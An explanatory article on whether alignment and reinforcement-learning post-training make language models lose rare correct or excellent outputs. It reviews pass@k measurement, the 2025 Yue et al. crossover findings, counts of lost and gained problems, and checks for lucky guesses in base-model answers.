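# Whether alignment training removes rare excellent outputs along with bad ones

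## What the claim is and how a model's best outputs are measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually differ. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible outputs, a few of them likely and almost all of them extremely unlikely.

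A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, score well with raters or earn rewards. Given a question, it may answer well, answer badly, or continue with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining, and a tuned model is one that has been through some of it. The chatbots and reasoning models the public uses are all tuned models.

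Researchers have repeatedly found that tuned models are far more reliable than base models but less varied. A stronger, contested claim is that post-training removes good outputs along with bad ones, so that a base model, sampled often enough, occasionally produces something better than the tuned model ever will. These rare outputs, much better than a model's typical output, make up its upper tail. A model can lose much of its variety and keep its upper tail, so evidence that chatbots are repetitive does not settle whether the stronger claim is true.

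### What each kind of post-training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a target answer, and adjust the model to make the target more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that, if nothing limits this process, the objective reaches its optimum when the model gives the target answer with probability one. Other good answers to the same prompt get no credit.

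Preference tuning trains a model to produce outputs that human or AI raters prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a reward model.

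Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's outputs with an automatic check instead of human judgments of quality. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up. The model attempts a problem, and a program returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training raises the probability of attempts that earned a 1 and lowers that of the rest.

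RLVR rewards correct answers, preference tuning rewards answers that raters like, and safety training may reward a refusal that is neither a correct answer nor an especially pleasing one. A finding about one of these methods does not automatically apply to the others. Much of the hard evidence about models' best outputs concerns RLVR on mathematics and code, because correctness is easy to count, but people who worry about "alignment training" often mean preference tuning or safety training.

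All of these methods narrow the range of outputs, and for the reward-based ones a short formula shows how. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. As Dierking and colleagues set out, the ideal solution gives each output y the probability

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and raters score one of them 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the favoured answer ends up with 73% of their joint probability. With β at 50 it has 99.3%. A slight preference has become a near-monopoly.

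Taken literally, the formula implies that RLVR should make rare correct answers more common, because every correct answer to a given problem has the same reward and training should therefore multiply their probabilities by the same factor. If real training loses such answers, it must differ from the ideal in some way. One possible reason is that the model learns only from the attempts it makes, so a valid approach it rarely tries gets little reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the concentration of outputs on fewer answers to maximising expected reward itself, even where several answers are equally valid. In preference tuning, even the ideal solution makes an excellent output rarer if raters undervalue it.

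The training recipe strongly affects how much variety a model loses and at which stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three ways of training the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They drew sixteen outputs per prompt on fifteen tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of the loss came from fine-tuning on the written reasoning of just two teacher models. The ordinary assistant kept 34%, with a sizeable share of the loss occurring during preference tuning. Models trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model kept 93%, but they were much less accurate on a single attempt. They scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning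 model.

### Rarer, good, findable

The claim involves three questions: whether good outputs became rarer, whether those outputs were actually good, and whether anyone could have picked them out from the rest. People often mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

Measures of variety are only loosely related to rarity, because they count bad outputs along with good ones. Karouzos and colleagues began to separate the two by measuring variety again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained once they left out the wrong programs, so the reasoning model had mostly stopped making varied mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained, and on mathematics, 57% to 64% did. Even the 83% doesn't show that training removed excellent outputs, because sixteen correct answers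 can resemble each other without a better one having been lost. On story prompts, the same two tuned models lost 63% of the base model's variety, but a model acting as judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That comparison is between typical stories, so it doesn't measure the quality of the best story in five hundred.

Whether anyone could find the good output depends on the selector, which is the test suite, proof checker, trained scoring model or person that picks one output from many. Picking takes very little effort with a test suite, but someone has to read poems to choose among them.

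### Less likely or out of reach

Post-training rarely deletes an output in any strict sense. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the arithmetic inside a language model gives every permitted token some positive probability, and therefore every finite text too. But post-training can change whether a text ever appears in practice. If a correct answer has probability s, then n independent samples contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so when s is far below 1/n the answer will almost never appear. Wu and colleagues define a model's "empirical support" as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once within a stated number of samples, so the measure depends on both the model and that number. If 256 samples contain no correct answer, the true chance of success in any one sample could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

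Counting question by question also exposes turnover that an average would hide. In one of their comparisons, 2,388 questions stayed within reach after RLVR, 48 came into reach and 175 dropped out. (The starting point there was a small model already fine-tuned on written reasoning, so it was not a base model.)

What a model can produce also depends on the prompt. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter base model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so they could see exactly which ones disappeared. Between the 50th and 275th training steps, success on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%. Meanwhile, the share of all valid solutions that turned up in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%, and the share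 of puzzles solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 60% to 39%. Zhou and Li then supplied only an opening, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. For openings that the trained model seldom chose on its own, the rate of valid completions rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, so the model could still finish many solutions that it seldom started.

Dierking and colleagues found a loss that was harder to reverse. They fine-tuned models towards one side of value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. At first the models could still take either side when told to, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. Further fine-tuning, only on recognising which side each answer expressed, restored much of the lost ability. An output that a model no longer produces on request may therefore still be recoverable by other means, though a user who can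 only prompt the model will see little difference.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the standard measure of what a model can do given many tries. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, so experimenters have to estimate. Drawing exactly k attempts and looking for a success works, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, instead drew a larger number n of attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

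1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k attempts, taken from the n, contains none of the correct ones. Averaging the result over all problems gives pass@k.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The shortcut of substituting c/n for p in the earlier formula is biased, and the bias affects rare successes. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print had a success chance of 0.005 per attempt, so its true pass@100 is about 0.39. With 200 attempts, the number they used, about 37% of evaluations will contain no correct attempt, and both methods will return zero. When exactly one attempt is correct, the unbiased estimator returns 0.5, which helps offset the zeros. The shortcut returns 0.39 in that case and averages only about 0.33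 over many evaluations.

Scores also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts help only if they differ. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature can therefore give one of them an unfair advantage.

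Pass@k assumes a perfect selector. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. Yue and colleagues chose it because they wanted to know which problems a model could solve at all, not how useful it would be in practice. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) add in *RLAD* that pass@k depends on both accuracy and diversity. A low score at large k can mean that a model is poor at the problems or that it keeps repeating the same attempt.

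An invented example shows how the measure can reverse a ranking. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.3 on each attempt and problem B with probability 0.01. After post-training, these probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.0001 for B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Tuned model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.513 |
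| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.816 |

With one attempt, the tuned model's score is almost three times the base model's. By the eighth attempt, the tuned model is almost certain to have solved A but still very unlikely to solve B, so its score stays near one half, while the base model continues to solve B occasionally. At 256 attempts, the base model scores about 0.96 and the tuned model about 0.51. This pattern, in which the tuned model leads at small k and the base model leads at large k, is called a crossover. Yue and colleagues reported it across benchmarks in mathematics and code.

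The last row shows that a problem "unsolved at 256" may still be solvable. The tuned model can still solve B, but it needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance, while the base model needs 69. Whether this hundredfold difference matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants one answer to each problem is clearly better off with the tuned model, but someone with a test suite and a large computing budget might prefer the base model.

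### When quality comes in degrees

Poems, essays and research ideas have no pass mark, so the natural procedure is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the selector ranks first. If the selector ranks perfectly, the relevant measure is the expected score of the best output, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) treats as the extension of pass@k to graded rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two measures are equal when every score is 0 or 1. The pass@k estimator also extends to graded scores. It sorts K scored samples from worst to best, multiplies the i-th score by C(i−1, k−1)/C(K, k), and sums the results. This weight is the probability that the i-th sample is the best in a random subset of k.

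A second invented example uses story drafts scored on an open-ended scale. The base model's drafts have a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The tuned model's have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The expected best score among n drafts is the mean plus the standard deviation times m(n), where m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal curve. The two models' expected best scores are equal when 4 + 2m = 6 + 0.8m, which gives m ≈ 1.667. This is between m(12) ≈ 1.629 and m(13) ≈ 1.668, so the base model's expected best score becomes higher than the tuned model's at about n = 13.

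| Drafts (n) | Base model, expected best | Tuned model, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 13 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

The same pattern appears in how often each model's drafts score above a given threshold. About 11% of the tuned model's drafts score above 7, compared with 7% of the base model's. At a threshold of 9 the order reverses, and one base draft in 160 scores above it, compared with one tuned draft in about 11,000. Which model gives more good drafts therefore depends on what score counts as good. All of this assumes perfect selection. A selector that picked at random would return a base draft scoring 4 on average, however many drafts it had to choose from.

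The number 13 depends entirely on the invented figures. If post-training had raised the mean to 8 with the same spread of 0.8, the base model would need well over a thousand drafts to catch up. If it had raised the mean and left the spread at 2, the base model would never catch up. The number also depends on assuming a normal curve, which fixes how often a draft scores 9 or 10 once the mean and standard deviation are known. Real scores may not follow that curve. Twenty drafts from each model would give a fair estimate of both averages but very little information about the one-in-a-thousand draft.

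## Base models overtaking tuned models on mathematics and code: the 2025 Tsinghua study

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released a study that gave evidence against many researchers' belief that RLVR let language models discover new ways of reasoning, much as reinforcement learning had let game-playing programs find strategies that nobody taught them. They revised it until November, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, made it a runner-up for its best paper award. Most arguments that training discards rare correct answers still start from the study's pass@k curves.

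### The models and the sampling

Most of the tuned models in the study came from other groups. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion) with their counterparts from SimpleRL-Zoo. That project applied reinforcement learning directly to base models and rewarded only correct answers. Its training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for strong results on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The other benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to olympiad questions.

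For code and for mathematics problems with images, the starting models had already had some post-training, because RLVR tends to be unstable and less effective on raw base models in those areas. One of the coding models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Those results therefore show what RLVR does to an assistant, but provide little evidence about the effects of earlier post-training.

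Both models in a pair got the same prompt and settings, with a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per response in most tests. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on the smallest benchmarks, including AIME24, and usually 128 on the larger ones. They gave the base models no worked examples, which developers usually supply to show a base model what kind of answer they want. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Omitting the examples probably exaggerates the tuned models' lead at k = 1. If anything, it makes the base models' lead at large k harder to achieve, so it is a poor explanation for that lead.

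### The curves cross

On every mathematics benchmark, the tuned models led at small k, and the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 questions. Oat-Zero and DAPO began far ahead of their base models on AIME24 and still ended up behind. The curves for code and for problems with images had the same shape. (Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-tested the SimpleRL-Zoo models with stricter statistics and found their crossovers much less certain than the plots suggest.)

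Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, so they could observe the change during training. They ran GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and kept another 821 for testing.

| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
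| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

According to the paper's summary of this run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Those figures start at step 150, and the test results are more informative. The first 150 steps raised single-attempt test accuracy by 14.9 of the total 18.1 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems within 256 attempts than the base model. Most of the loss in this run therefore came after step 150, when training was adding little accuracy on new problems.

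### Which problems disappeared

An average could fall because every hard problem became slightly harder or because the model stopped solving a few of them altogether. To find out which had happened, Yue and colleagues plotted a histogram of accuracy on Minerva, counting how many questions each model answered correctly in 10% of attempts, 20% of attempts and so on. After RLVR, more questions were close to 100% and fewer were at 10% or 20%, but more were also at exactly zero. The model had become reliable on some questions it used to solve occasionally and had stopped solving others.

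They then listed the individual problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the tuned model lost four that its starting model had solved and gained one. These numbers are very small. If losses and gains were equally likely, all four changes on AIME24 would go in the same direction about one time in eight.

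The paper claims that RLVR adds no new solutions and that it loses old ones. Only the second claim bears on whether training removes rare good outputs, but people often cite the near-subset result for both.

The perplexity test concerns only the first claim. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave the actual next tokens a geometric average probability of about 83%. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random, drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the tuned model, and measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. The tuned model's responses were about as surprising to the base model as its own more typical ones. They concluded that the tuned model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

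Two problems are far too few for a conclusion about all reasoning paths, and a response can have low perplexity even if it includes a few steps that the base model would practically never take. Consider a response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2. If five of its tokens were instead decisive choices to which the base model gave a probability of one in 10,000 each, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.26, but the base model would make all five choices together about once in 10²⁰ tries. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) argues roughly that reinforcement learning contributes a small number of such decisions that the base model would not make.

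The claim has also varied in strength. The Decoder quoted the lead author, Yang Yue, as writing that RLVR "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve." On their project page, Yue and colleagues deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they leave open the possibility that larger models and more data could change the result. They weaken the claim further in their conference slides, writing that very few problems are solvable only by the tuned model and limiting the conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. But they also report the same pattern in a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

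### Could a different recipe or a higher temperature fix it?

The pattern does not appear to be specific to GRPO. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model on the same Omni-MATH problems with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They emphasise that the results were similar and that every tuned model's single-attempt accuracy remained far below the base model's pass@256, by more than 40 points on the test problems.

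The detailed scores are more favorable to RLVR than the paper's summary. On the test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 for DAPO to 69.7 for Reinforce++, compared with 69.1 for the base model, and three of the six algorithms scored slightly above it. On MATH500, whose problems were not part of the training, all six did. The GRPO figures come from step 150, before that model's larger losses. The comparison shows that RLVR can more than double single-attempt accuracy with almost no loss in pass@256, at least for a while.

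The model may also have made too few attempts per problem during training to find its own rare successes. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the tuned one. This run stopped after 220 steps for lack of computing power, so it doesn't show what a full run with many more attempts would do.

The third control was a KL penalty, the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is strange because the penalty should, in theory, help preserve what the base model could do. A single setting is not enough to conclude that such penalties do harm.

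The most useful control tested whether the tuned model fell behind at large k only because its samples varied too little. Training lowers a model's entropy, or uncertainty about each next token, so its samples vary less at the same temperature. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy was about equal to the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC23, another competition set, that took a temperature of 0.9 and roughly doubled the tuned model's entropy. Its pass@k improved a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

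A higher temperature spreads probability over more words at every step, and most of that extra variety is unrelated to the choice of method. Wu and colleagues found a related mismatch when they measured the entropy of next tokens and final answers separately. After RLVR, DAPO-32B had a token entropy of 0.29, up from 0.18 in its base model, but its answer entropy had fallen from 1.61 to 0.61. Its next tokens had become less predictable while its final answers had become much more alike.

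### Why distillation behaved differently

Distillation means fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5 base model specialised in mathematics with two models trained from it. One was Oat-Zero, trained by RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the other by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning generated by its reasoning model R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed clearly above the base model's at every k.

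Their explanation is that a model trained with RLVR learns only from its own attempts, whereas a teacher's solutions can contain steps the student would hardly ever have tried. This makes sense, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two tuned models differ in training data as well as method.

Wu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, using the same mathematical base model and dataset for both methods and drawing 256 samples per question. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18 relative to the base model, while reinforcement learning with the DAPO algorithm gained 12 and lost 34. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. Fine-tuning matched or raised the base model's total on all six benchmarks. DAPO lowered it on four, but often did better than fine-tuning with only a few attempts.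 On Minerva, DAPO answered 41% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model.

So post-training does not have to shrink the set of problems a model can solve. This is compatible with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues, who traced nearly all of a reasoning model's lost variety to fine-tuning on teacher models' reasoning. A model can learn to solve more problems while using fewer ways to solve each one.

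### Other counts of lost and gained problems

Wu and colleagues provide the largest set of counts, including the comparison with 175 losses and 48 gains. They compared eight models with their starting models, question by question. For the mathematics benchmarks, they usually drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, several times as many as Yue and colleagues drew. The other seven comparisons are below, with the last column giving losses as a share of the questions the starting model had solved.

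| Model after RLVR | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, first version | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 6.4% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 12.0% |
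| Kangheng-OVR 7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 0.5% |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but they are mostly small. The two 14-billion-parameter models could still solve 99% of the problems their starting points could solve. The smallest models lost more, but they also differ in training recipe, so size may not be the cause. Most of the starting points were distilled reasoning models, so the counts show the effect of RLVR at the end of a longer training process, not the difference between a raw base model and a finished assistant.

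The totals also combine tasks with very different results. On puzzles about counting the legs in a group of animals, the first ProRL model was right 28% of the time on one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both models reached 100% with enough samples. On a few other puzzle types, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

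Wu and colleagues also tracked a distilled model on OlympiadBench during training and saw the same late deterioration as in the Omni-MATH run. By step 30 the model had lost 22 problems and gained 13, and by step 300 it had lost 61 and gained only 5. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise found that RLVR enabled a model to solve some previously unsolved problems within 256 attempts, but that it lost some of these again as training continued. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports a consistent pattern across three training runs, with the losses concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved.

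Some replications are much weaker. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested two small Qwen models with 256 samples and found that the curves met at large k, without a clear base-model lead. The base models already solved about 96% to 97% of the test problems at that point, which left little room for a difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as a crossover, but the test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 20 before training and 19 after.

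*AuXSpec* (2026) is a clear counterexample. It used RLVR to train a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, starting from a version already fine-tuned on the task. Within 256 samples, the RLVR model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned version did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved. The RLVR model stayed ahead at every k, finishing at 96.3% compared with 85.7%. Benchmark mathematics may be an unusually bad place to look for gains, because strong base models already solve nearly all of it given enough attempts.

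### From "the base model can sample it" to "training removed it"

If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts and the tuned model never does, chance alone, rather than training, could explain the difference, because successes that rare often fail to turn up in a particular batch. Even testing the same model twice would produce some "lost" problems and some "gained" ones, in roughly equal numbers. Chance could easily explain the 23 losses and 16 gains of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but not the 163 losses and 36 gains of ProRL, where training must have made many correct answers less likely.

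Wu and colleagues also have some direct evidence of this. They took solutions from two outside models, R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, under both ProRL and its starting model. For questions that only the starting model had solved, perplexity was higher under ProRL in every comparison. On AIME24, for example, it rose from 1.70 to 2.12 for Sonnet 4's solutions. It also rose for questions that neither model had solved, so RLVR seems to have lowered the probability the model assigns to other models' reasoning fairly generally.

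Tuning can make a correct answer less likely without removing it. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron had reported that their model solved four AIME24 problems, within 64 samples each, that its starting model could not. Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model more and found that it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. They took this as a sign that the starting model had unused potential. But more sampling might also let their own tuned model solve some of the four AIME24 problems it missed. It is defensible either to count a large change in probability as a change in ability or not to, but the same standard has to apply to increases and decreases.

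A large enough decrease in the probability of a correct answer is still a loss for someone who can draw only a few hundred samples. The better-supported counts suggest that this happens on a small share of hard problems. They do not show that the lost answers were better than those the tuned model gives elsewhere, because the benchmarks record only whether an answer is correct, not how ingenious it is.

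Critics have raised the more basic objection that any sampler succeeds with enough tries, so a high pass@k proves nothing. Yue and colleagues reply that it matters how likely success is. Choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a particular 200-token solution about once in 10⁸⁹⁵ attempts, while their base models needed 128 or 1,024. This reply is convincing for code, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by accident.

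Pass@1024 is less reliable on AIME24, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the automatic check ignores the reasoning. Random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that pass@1024 can be noisy on such benchmarks, and they read a small sample of the reasoning by hand to see whether the base model's rare correct answers came from valid reasoning.

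## Whether the base model's rare correct answers are lucky guesses

### How guessing inflates pass@k

A lucky guess is a correct final answer that the written reasoning does not support. The automatic checks on mathematics benchmarks compare only final answers, so they count lucky guesses as successes, and every extra attempt adds another chance of one. On AIME, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a pass@1 of only 0.1%. With 1,024 tries per problem, it would have a 64% chance of hitting each answer and would get about 19 of a year's 30 problems right on average.

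A wrong method still uses the numbers in the problem, so it may produce the right answer much more often than the once in 1,000 tries expected from uniform guessing, or never. If a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, some will eventually lead to correct answers, but extra attempts don't help a model that repeats the same mistake. Some of the base model's steep rise at large k could therefore come from varied mistakes that happen to give the right answer.

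Programs are much harder to get right by luck. A test suite runs the program on many inputs and compares each output with the expected one. If a wrong program had an even chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass all of them about once in a million attempts. Real tests overlap, and a small suite can miss a bug, but a program that passes even a small suite usually does most of what the task requires.

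### Reading the base model's solutions by hand

Yue and colleagues checked by hand the GSM8K questions that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For each question, they read every chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) that led to a correct answer. The base model had 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain. The tuned model also had 25, of which 23 had at least one valid chain.

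For AIME24, they first tried to remove the problems that were easy to guess. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer repeatedly without any reasoning, and discarded the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves changed little. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid chain of reasoning for five out of six, not counting a seventh whose reasoning skipped too many steps to judge, and the tuned model had one for four out of six. On mathematics problems with images, both models had one for seven out of eight.

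These checks show that some of the base model's rare successes are real, but the samples are tiny. Five out of six gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to nearly 100% for the true share. The GSM8K result is more precise, with a lower limit of about 80%, but it concerns school problems. The AIME filter removes only problems whose answers the model can guess without reasoning, so it would miss a problem on which a flawed argument happens to produce the right number.

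Whether a correct answer counts as a lucky guess also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME24 solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One, about filling a grid with digits, is sound. The other, about residents who own various objects, adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and later subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. The method is correct, so "lucky guess" is too harsh, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

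### Checking the reasoning with a model

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check the chains of thought, because reading thousands of them by hand is impractical. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct.

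Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as the judge. They instructed it to look for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, even when the answer was right. They ran it three times on each chain and combined the verdicts in three ways, accepting a chain if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were. The lenient rule guards against rejecting good reasoning, and the strict rule against accepting bad reasoning. Both work best if the judge's errors are independent, but a model that misses a mistake once may well miss it again.

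One study compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on five benchmarks. When only final answers counted, the results showed the familiar pattern of the base model catching up with the tuned one as attempts increased, and sometimes passing it. When the reasoning also had to be valid, the tuned model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve most of those problems with valid reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva the tuned model showed no improvement.

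In the first version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote that RLVR encourages correct reasoning "for all values of K" and called pass@k flawed. In the published version, they limit the claim to suitable training recipes and to hard benchmarks that the model has not seen.

The results for individual AIME problems are more informative than the curves. For these, Wen and colleagues used a larger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and accepted a chain if at least two of the judge's three verdicts were favourable. Each model made 1,024 attempts per problem.

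| Problems solved at least once, out of 30 | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct answer | 26 | 27 |
| AIME 2024, correct answer and valid reasoning | 15 | 23 |
| AIME 2025, correct answer | 23 | 26 |
| AIME 2025, correct answer and valid reasoning | 9 | 23 |

On four problems, two from each year, the base model gave 16 correct answers in total and the tuned model gave none. Counting answers alone would make these problems look like losses, but the judge did not accept the reasoning behind any of the 16. The tuned model had at least one correct answer with accepted reasoning on every problem where the base model had one. For this pair of models, there is no sign that training left the tuned model unable to solve any AIME problem that the base model had solved properly.

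Some of the rejected solutions clearly don't justify their correct answers. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model wrote a Python program, which nobody ran, and stated that its output was 259. The program solved the wrong equations, but 259 was correct. On an AIME 2024 geometry problem, the base model set up some formulas, skipped the calculation and gave the right answer, 104. It may have remembered the answer, since the 2024 problems may have been in the pretraining data. A remembered answer isn't a guess, but it isn't evidence of reasoning that training could have removed.

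### Rare answers are the least trustworthy

Lucky guesses are easier to detect on multiple-choice questions, because the success rate of random guessing is known. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) drew 32 answers per question from two Llama 3 models on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions with five options each. Random guessing would get about 6.4 of the 32 right. From the number of correct answers, they calculated the probability that the model's true success rate on a question was above one in five. When few answers were correct, this probability was close to zero, and a language model used as a judge seldom found even one valid chain of reasoning among the 32. Valid chains became more common as the probability rose. According to Schumann and Riezler, Meta's Llama 3 developers had already noticed faulty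 explanations behind correct answers to rarely solved questions.

The AIME results of Wen and colleagues follow the same pattern. On problems that the base model answered correctly in more than 10% of attempts, the judge accepted the reasoning behind 67% of the correct answers. On the other problems, it accepted only 25%. The base model's lead at large k depends on problems that it rarely solves, and its correct answers to those problems are the most likely to be lucky guesses.

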